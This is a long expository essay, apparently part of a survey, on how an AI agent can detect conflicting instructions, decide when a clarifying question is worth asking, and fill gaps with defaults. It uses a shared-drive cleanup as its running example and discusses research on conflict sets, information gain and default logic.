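This approach needs a minimal conflict set, which is a set of contradictory statements that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A long list can contain one minimal set of two statements and another of seven, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) looked for minimal sets partly because they knew of no practical algorithm for finding the smallest.

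### Removing statements one at a time

The simplest method goes through the list once. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, give it in three steps:

1. Remove a statement and test the rest.
2. If the rest still conflict, leave the statement out. If they no longer conflict, put it back.
3. Move to the next statement and repeat.

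The instructions that remain at the end form a minimal conflict set. Suppose the person responsible for the drive gave eight instructions: (1) free 200 GB, (2) delete nothing from Finance, (3) delete nothing changed in the last year, (4) don't rename any folders, (5) keep a log, (6) work only after six in the evening, (7) finish by Friday and (8) send an email when done. Removing the first makes the rest satisfiable, so the agent puts it back, and it does the same with the second and third. The conflict remains when the agent removes each of the other five, so they stay out. The method takes eight tests, one for each instruction.

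QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker devised in 2004, tries to discard many statements with a single test. It splits the list in half and tests the first half. If the first half conflicts on its own, the algorithm discards the second. Otherwise the second half must contain part of the conflict, so the algorithm searches it while holding the first half fixed. Then it searches the first half, holding fixed only the statements it has just found. It splits each half in the same way until single statements are left. After a test has shown that the eight instructions conflict, the search goes as follows.

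| Instructions tested | Satisfiable? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | 5 to 8 are not needed |
| 1, 2 | Yes | 3 or 4 belongs to the conflict |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | 4 is not needed, so 3 belongs |
| 3 | Yes | 1 or 2 belongs |
| 1, 3 | Yes | 2 belongs |
| 2, 3 | Yes | 1 belongs |

This takes six tests instead of eight, which is a small saving, and an unlucky order could have made it slower than the simple method. In general, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k tests to find a conflict set of k statements among n. For a conflict of three, the limit is about 14 tests with eight statements and about 56 with a thousand, while the simple method needs a thousand tests for a thousand statements. An agent with one user and a short list of instructions can use either method. Divide and conquer matters more when the agent also has to follow a company's whole rulebook, or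 when each test is slow.

An SMT solver may do some of this work, because it can return the statements that caused an inconsistency. In an example from Campigotto and colleagues, a solver receives five conditions on three whole numbers: x + y + z ≤ 3, x ≤ y, z = 2, x ≥ 2 and x ≠ z. It returns only the first four as the reason for failure.

### What to offer the person

A minimal conflict set shows which statements clash. The person also needs to know what each way out would cost. With one conflict, giving up any one of its statements is enough, and often the person can give up only part of one. The amounts for the shared drive depend on the folder that nobody has mentioned:

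| What gives way | If the shared folder may go | If the shared folder must stay |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Lower it to 90 GB | Lower it to 50 GB |
| The Finance rule | Allow 110 GB of old Finance files | Allow all 150 GB of them |
| The rule on recent files | Allow 110 GB of recent files | Allow 150 GB of them |

The person could also split the loss between Finance and recent files. Or they could reject every option and buy more storage, which no analysis of their three statements would have suggested. The agent's message should allow for answers it doesn't list.

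The list gets long when there are several conflicts. Suppose the person has also said "finish by Friday" and "don't start until I'm back on Monday". A repair now has to resolve both conflicts. There are three ways to resolve the first and two ways to resolve the second, which makes six repairs. Ten separate conflicts of two statements each would give 1,024. That is too many for a person to read, so Junker's method accepts a ranking of the statements by importance and uses it to choose which conflict or repair to present.

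Reporting only one conflict can also mislead. Someone who gives up the Finance rule to solve the problem will be annoyed to learn that a second conflict still blocks the job, and might have chosen differently had they known. People often want to see which of their wishes are compatible as well as which ones clash.

### Conflicts that depend on circumstances

Some instructions are compatible most of the time. Suppose the agent manages the drive permanently and has orders to delete the oldest files whenever the drive is 95 per cent full, but to delete nothing during an audit. It can follow both orders until the drive reaches 95 per cent during an audit, which might not happen for years.

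Van Lamsweerde and colleagues studied this weaker kind of conflict, called divergence, in 1998. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, illustrate it with a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high, and off when there is methane. The two goals clash only if the water is high and methane is present at the same time. That circumstance is a boundary condition. Given the facts about the domain, a circumstance B is a boundary condition for a set of goals if:

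- nothing can satisfy all the goals when B holds,
- removing any one goal makes the others satisfiable together with B, and
- B is more than a restatement that the goals are not all met.

The third condition rules out the useless answer that the goals fail whenever they fail. The second is the same minimality test used for an ordinary conflict set, so the agent can treat "the drive fills up during an audit" as an extra statement and look for the instructions that clash with it.

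The harder part is thinking of the circumstance in which the goals conflict. Degiovanni and colleagues automate this with a program that builds a graph of every way of satisfying the goals over time, removes the branches that lead to contradictions, and examines what lies outside the graph. For the mine, the program returned a broader condition than "high water and methane" because it also included high water with the pump off. That case simply violates one of the goals, so the method needs a further check for minimality.

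Engineers can get far more boundary conditions from such tools than they can use. In *Unavoidable Boundary Conditions*, Cirelli, Alrajeh and Uchitel argue that the standard definition is too weak and that finding the few relevant conditions is still an open problem. An agent has the same difficulty. Asking about the audit in advance takes little time and is better than discovering the conflict at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to resolve it, but asking about twenty unlikely coincidences before starting would exhaust most people's patience. An agent could reasonably raise only the conflicts that are likely or would be hard to repair.

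### Robots that explain why a task is impossible

In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built a system that takes a robot's task in ordinary English and either produces a controller that provably carries it out or explains why none exists. *Provably Correct Reactive Control from Natural Language* (Lignos and colleagues, 2015) describes the explanations in more detail. When a user says "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera", the system reports that the first two instructions conflict and leaves out the third.

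In that example anybody could see the conflict. In another, a hospital robot has four instructions:

- Don't activate your camera in any restricted area.
- Avoid the lounge.
- Start in the central hall.
- Always activate your camera.

The hall is a restricted area, so the robot breaks a rule as soon as it starts. The system names all four statements, including the one about the lounge. That statement matters because the lounge is unrestricted and next to the hall, so if the robot were allowed in, it could move there as it switched the camera on. A person reading the list might easily have missed this solution, since the lounge statement seems unrelated to cameras.

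Each explanation quotes the user's sentences and then gives the system's interpretation of them. Showing the logical formulas would not help most people correct their instructions.

When instructions fail only in some circumstances, the user needs a different kind of explanation. "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are compatible unless the user walks into the kitchen. For these cases, Lignos and colleagues let the user play a game, controlling the robot while the program controls its surroundings. The program puts the person to be followed in the kitchen. When the user tries to move the robot there too, the program blocks the move and shows which instruction forbids it. The user can then drop the restriction or add the assumption that the person never enters the kitchen. The system did not yet suggest such repairs itself.

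These examples show that a program can trace a failure to particular sentences. They are weaker evidence that people then resolve the conflict well, because the user study measured how well the system understood commands. The system also can't explain failures that come from the way the vehicle moves, only those with logical causes.

### Told both "true" and "false"

An agent also has to store contradictory answers until the person settles them, which is dangerous under classical logic because a program can derive any statement from a contradiction. Suppose the agent's records contain both "the agent may delete the Finance files" and "the agent may not delete the Finance files". The first record implies that the agent may delete the Finance files or may wipe the whole drive, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second record rules out deleting the Finance files, so the program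 concludes that the agent may wipe the whole drive.

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a remedy in *How a Computer Should Think* (1977). The computer marks each statement with one of four values, according to what it has been told:

| Value | What the computer has been told | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | Only "true" | Everyone says the agent may delete the folder |
| False | Only "false" | Everyone says it may not |
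| Both | "True" by some, "false" by others | Two colleagues disagree |
| Neither | Nothing | Nobody has mentioned the folder |

The argument for wiping the drive now fails. The statement about Finance has the value "both", so the "or" statement and the denial of its first part both count as at least true. Neither supports wiping the drive, so the statement about wiping it keeps whatever value it had before. The contradiction doesn't spread to other statements, and the agent can go on reasoning about everything else.

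The four values also preserve a difference that a probability can lose. Under the simplest noise model, one "yes" and one "no" about the shared folder return the agent's probability to what it was before it asked. Belnap's scheme records "both" after the conflicting answers and "neither" when nobody has answered. The agent should show the person the two answers in the first case and ask for an answer in the second.

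Belnap's values help less with the main conflict on the drive. Nobody has denied any of the three instructions, so each is marked "true", and the agent still needs a solver to do the arithmetic that reveals the clash. Four values are also too few when computers pass their conclusions to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives a report from one computer that a sentence is only true, and from another that it is both true and false. The server then has conflicting reports about what information the other computers received, and none of the four values can record that conflict. The same could happen to an agent that gets its instructions through other agents.

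### Settling the matter without asking

The person may be asleep, or may have asked not to be bothered. Four rules of precedence are common, and lawyers have long applied the first three to conflicting laws.

An agent using the "latest statement wins" rule follows whatever the person said last. This works when people change their minds. If they asked for 200 GB on Monday and 100 GB on Tuesday, they presumably want 100 GB. The rule fails when they have forgotten an earlier instruction. Someone who said "never touch Finance" in March and says "clear out everything older than two years" in June has probably not withdrawn the first instruction. The rule is also arbitrary when everything arrives in one message, since the order of clauses in a sentence is little evidence of what matters.

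The rule "the most specific statement wins" handles some of those cases better. If the person says to keep everything from the last year but to delete the folder "temp", the instruction about one folder is probably a deliberate exception. But the rule can't decide between an instruction about Finance files and one about files older than two years, because the two groups overlap and neither instruction is more specific. It can also let a specific instruction override a prohibition that was never meant to have exceptions. If a company forbids deleting anything that a court may want to see, and an employee names one such file for deletion without knowing its status, an agent following this rule would destroy evidence.

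The rule "the higher authority wins" would protect that file, because company policy outranks an employee. It doesn't resolve contradictions when all the statements come from one person, as they do on the shared drive. Rank may also have little to do with knowledge. A director who wants 200 GB freed outranks the archivist who knows that one folder holds the only copies of the company's contracts.

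"A prohibition beats a goal" is the most cautious of the four rules, since an unmet goal can usually wait but a deleted file may be gone for good. On the drive, the agent would delete no more than 90 GB and report that it had fallen short. But the rule depends on wording. "Keep 200 GB free" is a goal, but the same requirement becomes a prohibition when phrased as "never let free space fall below 200 GB". The rule also can't settle a conflict between two prohibitions, such as the one in the mine, where running the pump in methane and letting the water rise are both dangerous.

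The rules can also contradict one another, and then the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Huang and colleagues reduce the need for precedence by first checking whether the two instructions apply at the same time. One of their skills recommends a software library for editing spreadsheets, and another allows only standard tools for auditing them. The merged skill can tell the agent to use the library while editing and the standard tools while auditing. If the system can't separate the instructions this way, it writes an explicit priority into the merged skill.

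On benchmarks of spreadsheet work, web browsing and software repair, agents using the merged skills succeeded 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 percentage points more often than agents whose instructions a model had rewritten, criticised and revised. So conflicts are worth settling before work starts. But a language model chose the priorities, and the success rates don't show whether the people who wrote the skills would have chosen the same ones. An agent that follows this second view could have the model draft the priorities and then ask the person to approve them.

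When nobody can answer, "a prohibition beats a goal" is the best of the four rules as a temporary measure, because it usually leaves the decision open. The other three are safer used as hints about which option to list first.

### Errors in the translation

A solver can only work on statements in a formal language, so people's answers must first be translated. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) call translating a robot's mission into logic laborious and error-prone, even for engineers. If the translation is wrong, the solver's answer will follow from the mistranslated statements, not from what the person meant.

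"Free 200 GB", for example, may mean that the agent should delete 200 GB or that the drive should end up with 200 GB free. If 120 GB is already free, the second reading requires deleting only 80 GB. The agent can do that without touching Finance or the recent files, so the instructions no longer contradict each other.

Such a false alarm does limited harm, because the person sees the supposed conflict and can correct it. The robot system of Lignos and colleagues makes that easier with its restatements. It also reports what it failed to understand. When a user typed "If there is a bomb, defuse it", the system replied that it didn't know what the user meant by "it", so the user could rephrase. Many of the system's other errors arose because its language software was trained mainly on news reports, which contain few commands.

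A missed conflict is worse. Suppose the translation protects a folder called "Finance", but half the department's records are in one called "Accounts". The solver then reports that the agent can meet the target, so the agent has no reason to consult anyone before it deletes the records. Reporting contradictions doesn't prevent this, so the agent would also have to show the person what its version of each rule covers, preferably with real file names, even when the solver finds no conflict.

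Language models have made the translation much quicker. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn instructions about what a robot must not do into short Python programs that a route planner can run. But the planner enforces every prohibition in the program, whether or not the person meant it.

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a job in which its mistakes are easier to catch. A robot's controller relies on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, and engineers have to repair the controller when an assumption turns out to be false. Purely formal methods of repair are too slow for large problems, so INPROVF uses a language model to propose repairs and a formal checker to verify them. A bad proposal wastes some time but doesn't reach the robot.

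The same division of work would suit the shared drive. A model could suggest ways out of the conflict, such as moving old Finance files to cheaper storage, and a solver could check that each one reaches the target and breaks no rule except those the person has agreed to relax. But the solver can check only the formal version of the rules, so if that version leaves out "Accounts", the solver will pass repairs that delete those records.

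## View three: ask until another question is not worth its cost

On the third view, an agent that doesn't know what a person wants should ask, because nobody else knows as much about it. A noise model can only interpret what the person has already said, and a solver can only find clashes among statements people have made. If the person responsible for the shared drive knows that the other team still uses its folder but hasn't thought to mention it, a question might reveal this when neither method would.

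An agent that guesses from what most people want, instead of asking, may misjudge a user whose intentions are different. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about language models trained to suit the average user. They consider such misjudgments especially harmful where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical treatment.

But questions take up the person's time and delay the work, and people who get too many of them stop reading them. Under a rule from decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, an agent keeps asking as long as the expected benefit of another answer, called the value of information, outweighs these drawbacks.

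### What one answer is worth

The value of information compares two ways of choosing:

value of information = expected result of choosing after the answer − expected result of choosing now

To calculate the first term, the agent works out its best action after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose that deleting the folder shared with the other team gains 1 if the person permits it and loses 100 if they don't, and that leaving it alone gains and loses nothing. As before, the chance that the folder is off limits is 0.3, and 10 per cent of answers are wrong.

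If the agent deletes the folder without asking, its expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3. Leaving the folder alone is better because the result is 0.

Now suppose the agent asks once. A "no" gives it no reason to delete. A "yes" lowers the chance that the folder is off limits to 0.045, but deletion still has an expected result of about −3.6, so the agent should still leave the folder alone. The answer therefore has no value, because either way the agent does what it would have done without asking.

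Two independent answers together have value. The chance that deletion is permitted and both answers are "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.567. The chance that it is forbidden and both are "yes" is 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. If the agent deletes the folder only after two "yes" answers, its expected result is 0.567 × 1 − 0.003 × 100, or about 0.27.

A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does. If the penalty for a wrong deletion is only 10, a single "yes" justifies deletion, and one answer is worth 0.63 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.33.

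The table extends the calculation to more answers and to a loss of 1.

| Independent answers | Wrong deletion loses 1 | Loses 10 | Loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Three | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Four | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| One answer that is never wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A single question is worth most when the stakes are moderate. If a wrong deletion loses only 1, the agent would expect to gain 0.4 by deleting the folder without asking, so an answer can add little. If a wrong deletion loses 100, one fallible answer can't make deletion safe enough.

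The agent often needs only a rough idea of the stakes, because with these error rates one answer is worth something whenever the loss is between about 0.26 and 21 times the gain. But if an impatient user answers carelessly and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, one answer is worth nothing even when the loss is 10.

These values assume independent answers. If the second "yes" only repeats a mistaken belief, two answers are worth no more than one.

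### Planning more than one question

An agent that evaluates only its next question can fail to ask a useful one. With a loss of 100, the first question is worth nothing on its own, so the agent would never ask it. Yet after a first "yes", a second answer is worth about 0.40. The agent has to consider the two questions together to see that the first is worth asking.

The agent should ask the second question only if the first answer is "yes", which brings the average down to 1.66 questions. If deleting the folder has a benefit of 1, this plan is worthwhile as long as the burden of each question is less than about 0.16. If the user would rather lose a sixth of the benefit than deal with another message, the agent should leave the folder alone without asking.

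Language models don't always ignore unhelpful answers, so a question can do harm even when answering it is no trouble. In theory this can't happen, because the agent can ignore the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an untrained model to ask the user questions sometimes made an agent less successful. One agent completed 15.4 per cent of its tasks without questions and 11.9 per cent with them. The drawbacks of a question therefore include the chance that the reply will distract the agent, as well as the trouble it gives the person.

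### Splitting the possibilities

The folder has only two possible states, and the agent has only two possible actions. Most requests can mean too many things for an agent to list them all, let alone put a value on every outcome. Current methods therefore sample some possibilities and look for the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. This expected reduction is called the information gain and is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

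Kobalczyk and colleagues give the example of a request to "write a function to search for an item in a list". The function might return the item's position or merely report whether the item is there. The request also leaves open what should happen if the item occurs twice or not at all. Their method, active task disambiguation, deals with such a request in five steps:

1. A language model writes a varied set of solutions that fit everything the user has said.
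2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each solution, the system works out how the user would answer each question if that solution were the right one.
4. The system asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.
5. It adds the user's answer to the requirements and starts again.

The model might write 20 plans for freeing space on the shared drive. If ten of them delete the shared folder and ten keep it, asking about the folder gains one bit of information, the most that a yes/no question can. If 19 plans keep a log and one doesn't, asking about the log gains about 0.29 bits.

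The method treats all the sampled solutions as equally likely, because the model's own probabilities may reflect habits that the user doesn't share. An experiment with the game of 20 Questions supports this choice. A model asked ten yes/no questions to identify an animal, then ranked its ten best guesses. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing from the list. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 with equal weights, compared with 4.1 when the method used the model's own probabilities and 4.9 when the model simply asked whatever seemed most informative.

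Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems, with up to four questions about what the program should do. On the harder of two collections, GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the hidden tests 36 per cent of the time before any questions, 63 per cent after four yes/no questions that the model chose unaided, and 75 per cent after four that the method selected. On the easier collection, using the method to select questions added only about two points for the same model. The advantage was generally smaller for more capable models, so it may well be smaller still for today's models.

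Choosing better questions takes more computation. With 20 solutions and 5 candidate questions, the method may need about 125 calls to the language model to choose one question, because the model has to answer every question for every solution. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this negligible compared with the value of the answer. That seems fair if the choice spares a busy person two or three useless messages.

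The answers in the programming experiment came from running a correct program, so they were never wrong. The method relies on this because it turns each answer into a requirement and discards every solution that doesn't meet it. If someone says "yes, delete it" by mistake, the system discards all the plans that keep the folder and doesn't ask about deleting it again. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they leave such noise out of their model for simplicity.

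The method also can't detect an unstated prohibition that none of its samples reflects. If all 20 plans delete the shared folder because the model didn't account for the folder being off limits, a question about the folder doesn't divide the plans, so it scores zero.

### Information that makes no difference

Information gain also does not account for the stakes. With the earlier figures, one question about the shared folder gains about 0.46 bits whether the loss from a wrong deletion is 1 or 100. But when the loss is 100, the answer has no value by itself.

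The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that 19 of the 20 plans delete the shared folder and one keeps it, while ten plans produce a report as a spreadsheet and ten as a text document. Asking about the report would gain a full bit of information and asking about the folder only 0.29, so the system asks about the report. But if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the folder is off limits and a wrong deletion means a loss of 100, the agent can't safely delete the folder without asking. A reliable answer about the folder would be worth 0.95, whereas an answer about the report would usually be worth little because most people would hardly care about its format.

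This weakness comes from using information gain to measure a question's value. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the general theory of Bayesian experimental design selects the question with the highest expected utility, and that information gain is only the most common measure of utility. An agent could first use the stakes to decide which doubts to ask about, then use information gain to find the clearest question about each.

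Information gain does have one practical advantage. An agent that values only its next answer would never begin the pair of questions about the folder, but an agent that seeks information would ask the first because the answer reduces its uncertainty. It would then need another rule for when to stop. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's score, but in their experiments every question costs the same, so the cost doesn't affect which question the agent chooses. They leave the problem of when to stop to future research.

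### Questions without a clear answer

An even split is misleading if people would answer a question unpredictably. Half of all users may prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but asking about this won't help a system recommend films. Choudhury and colleagues therefore subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew what it was trying to find out:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the truth were known

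They illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions about a famous person. The system already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century, and its candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The numbers in the example are invented.

| Possible question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
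| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answers to the questions about Europe and metal are both uncertain. Knowing who the person is would nearly always settle whether he is European, but the system would still have to guess his taste in metal. "Is this folder important?" has the same problem as the metal question. Some people would say "yes" about a folder they are happy to lose, and others would say "no" about one that has to stay. "Would anyone lose work if I deleted this folder?" is a better question because the answer depends more closely on what the agent needs to know.

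BED-LLM scores every candidate question in this way. It also checks its list of possibilities against all the earlier answers, because language models often propose things that those answers have ruled out. With GPT-4o asking the questions, it identified 93 of 100 animals within 20 questions. A method that looked only for even splits identified 83, and GPT-4o identified 45 without either method. When Choudhury and colleagues kept the scoring but removed the check against earlier answers, the system identified only 25. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping track of earlier answers, which an agent on the shared drive could do without calculating how many bits of information each question would provide.

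In a second experiment, the system asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations suited the users better than those of simpler methods, most clearly when the questions and answers came from different kinds of model. That is encouraging because real users also differ from the model that generates the questions. Unlike real users, however, the simulated ones had written profiles to consult and couldn't get bored.

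BED-LLM allows for unclear answers when it chooses a question, but it still drops possibilities that make an earlier answer too improbable. With a strict threshold, one mistaken answer could eliminate the true possibility. *CA-BED* plans several turns of a conversation in which the replies may be ambiguous or incomplete, and treats its uncertainty as a matter of degree.

### Training a model to ask

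Scoring dozens of possibilities before every question is slow, so researchers have begun to train models to produce informative questions directly. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues more than double a small model's success rate at 20 Questions by training it with expected information gain as the reward (*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*).

Deng and colleagues apply the idea to agents that use tools. They train a separate model, the clarifier, which reads the agent's conversation and decides whether to put a question to the user. During training the system knows the user's true goal, written out in words. The clarifier's reward is the amount by which the exchange makes that goal more probable:

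reward = average log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(true goal | conversation)

The average is over the pieces of text that make up the written goal. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is zero. Because a question whose answer only adds clutter can make the true goal look less probable, and so score worse than silence, the training covers whether to ask as well as what to ask.

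If the simulated user gave details in reply to any question, the clarifier could earn its reward with a vague "Can you tell me more?" Deng and colleagues therefore instructed the simulated user to give details only when a question was specific and relevant.

The clarifier was tested on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools to change orders or bookings. It raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps on average, because the answers saved some agents from fruitless actions. An untrained clarifier several times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0 per cent.

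These gains are small in absolute terms. With only 50 airline tasks, one agent's improvement of three percentage points amounts to one or two tasks. In the weakest result, one of the smaller agents succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time with the vague request and only 18 per cent when Deng and colleagues gave it the user's full intentions at the start. Nearly all its failures had some cause other than missing information, so no question to the user could have prevented them.

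When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions allowed, the average success rate rose from about 15 to over 21 per cent, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to repetitive exchanges that distracted the agent.

The clarifier asks a question only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That works when a search for an order number fails, because the agent can search again. On the shared drive, the question would come too late if the tool had already deleted files, so an agent that follows this view has to raise its doubts about prohibitions before it acts. The reward has a similar limitation, because it credits a question about a prohibition only if the written goal mentions that prohibition.

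### Open questions, yes/no questions and concrete cases

An agent can ask about prohibitions in at least three ways. It can ask an open question, such as "Is there anything I must not touch?" It can propose a rule for the person to accept or reject: "Are folders shared with other teams off limits?" Or it can present a case: "This folder was last changed three years ago, but someone from the other team opened it on Monday. Should I delete it?"

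*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared these forms in an experiment with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Others wrote a description of their preferences instead. All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from their answers or descriptions. Li and colleagues call the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

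For articles and bread, all three kinds of question led to significantly better predictions than no information. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions on every subject, although the study was too small to establish this for bread. People also found it less tiring to answer yes/no questions or judge cases than to write a description.

The email address task comes closest to finding prohibitions, because participants had to work out what to reject. In this task, only the concrete cases significantly improved the predictions. With written descriptions, the predictions were slightly worse than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu", so a single example was enough to show that they didn't hold the rule they had stated.

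That is some reason to use concrete cases when an agent needs to know where a limit lies, but the evidence is fairly weak because only about 20 people took part in each version of the email task. Li and colleagues also counted wrongly accepting an address as no worse than wrongly rejecting one, whereas an agent with access to someone's files must worry much more about the first mistake. They also didn't test whether any form of question helps people remember prohibitions they had forgotten.

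Cases probably help people remember because it is easier to recognise a file that matters than to list all such files from memory. But if 1 per cent of the files on the agent's deletion list are off limits, a random sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. The agent should instead show the files that look most likely to be exceptions, such as those that other people have opened recently or that exist nowhere else.

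A judgment on one case also leaves the reason unclear. Someone who says "keep that folder" may want to protect everything the other team uses, or only that folder. The agent can ask a yes/no question about the broader rule and then test the rule on another case.

Of the three forms, only an open question could have revealed, say, a planned audit that makes some of the old files important again. But an open question takes more effort to answer, because the person has to search their memory and compose a reply. In the study by Li and colleagues, open questions worked particularly well for reading tastes, where almost any hobby a person mentions is informative. "Is there anything I must not touch?" is harder to answer, since people seldom think of prohibitions unprompted.

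An agent can ask about a concrete case and let the person answer freely. In the programming experiments by Kobalczyk and colleagues, the yes/no questions proposed an input and an output and asked whether the pair was correct. The open questions gave only the input and asked what the output should be. After four questions chosen by the method, GPT-4o-mini's programs for the harder problems passed the tests 75 per cent of the time with yes/no questions and 87 per cent with open ones. For the shared drive, the agent could ask "What should I do with this folder?" The person might reply "archive it" or "ask Priya first", neither of which is a yes or no. Answering this way would take a person more effort, though it took no more for the program that supplied the answers in the experiment.

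Suggested answers can reduce that effort. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ask about one missing detail at a time and offer a few options with each question. Their vague tasks lacked between three and four details on average, and they graded each detail by importance. For "locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is essential, while the meaning of "best" matters less. An agent that asks about the most important details first can stop early without missing them. The model recovered over 70 per cent of the most important details but never asked about the rest.

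For the shared drive, an agent might first ask one open question about what it must not touch. It might then show the person the five or ten riskiest items on its deletion list, each with the options "delete", "keep", "archive" and "I don't know". It could skip any question whose answer would not change what it does with a file.

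## View four: fill gaps with sensible defaults and carry on

The fourth view is that an agent should fill a gap with the most sensible default available and keep working until somebody corrects it.

Nobody can state everything a task requires. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that there are far more things a robot shouldn't do than things it should, and that people easily forget to mention what it shouldn't do because the world they have arranged already satisfies most of those wishes. Linguistics research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) treats leaving things unspecified as a common feature of human language in general.

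Most gaps can also be filled in an obvious way. English judges will read a missing term into a contract if both sides would have said "Oh, of course!" to an "officious bystander" who suggested it. An agent that asks about every such point is similarly officious, because the user would find the answers obvious.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the person wants its report as a spreadsheet or a text document, but nine in ten people would want a spreadsheet. If answering a question takes the person half a minute and getting a wrong report redone takes two minutes, assuming a spreadsheet takes up an average of 12 seconds of their time, compared with 30 for asking. The same reasoning wouldn't justify deleting a folder that nobody can restore.

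Even good defaults fail when there are many of them. If the agent fills 20 gaps and each guess has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36 per cent of the time. So a good assistant also tells the person what it has assumed and accepts correction. For the correction to be worth anything, the agent has to be able to undo what it did. On the shared drive it could move doubtful files to other storage instead of erasing them. (A recycle bin on the same drive would free no space.)

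### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts arrive. Defaults can't work like that, because the agent has to drop an assumption when it learns better. Raymond Reiter gave a formal account of this in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). A default rule in his system has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

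If the agent believes the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else it believes, it may adopt the conclusion. The standard example is that a bird flies unless there is reason to think it doesn't. A rule for the shared drive might be:

the file is old : the agent may delete it / the agent may delete it

The agent believes it may not delete Finance files, so the justification fails for those files and the rule doesn't apply. Whoever wrote the rule didn't have to list Finance as an exception. If the person later says "keep the 2019 contracts", the agent can no longer conclude that it may delete them, but it keeps its other assumptions.

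Two defaults can conflict. Suppose the agent also has this one:

the file is in a shared folder : the agent may not delete it / the agent may not delete it

The 40 GB in the folder shared with the other team are also old, so both defaults could apply, but whichever the agent applies first blocks the other. Reiter's logic therefore produces two consistent sets of beliefs, called extensions, and doesn't rank them. The agent could pick one or rely only on conclusions that appear in both, which leaves the folder undecided and gives the agent a reason to ask. Whoever writes the rules could also change the justification of the first default to "the agent may delete it and it is not shared". Then only the second default applies to the folder, but someone has to think of shared folders in advance.

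Reiter's test also ignores how often a default is right and what happens when it is wrong, so it treats "assume a spreadsheet" the same way as "assume the file may be deleted". The test checks only whether a default contradicts something the agent believes, so an agent that knows less will assume more. If the agent never looked at the sharing settings, the first default lets it delete the folder.

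### Rules that close every gap at once

A default fills one kind of gap. A closure rule settles every action that the person hasn't mentioned. The permissive closure rule is that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. (The restrictive rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, belongs to the fifth view.)

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin analysed such rules in *Normative Systems* (1971). To find the gaps in a body of law, they listed the properties that matter, formed every combination, and checked which combinations the law settles. Three properties matter on the shared drive: whether a file is in Finance, whether it is recent and whether it is in a shared folder. The person's two prohibitions settle six of the eight combinations. The other two are old files from outside Finance in shared folders and in ordinary folders. Because the person asked to free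 space, deleting the files in ordinary folders is a sensible default. The permissive closure rule also lets the agent delete the ones in shared folders.

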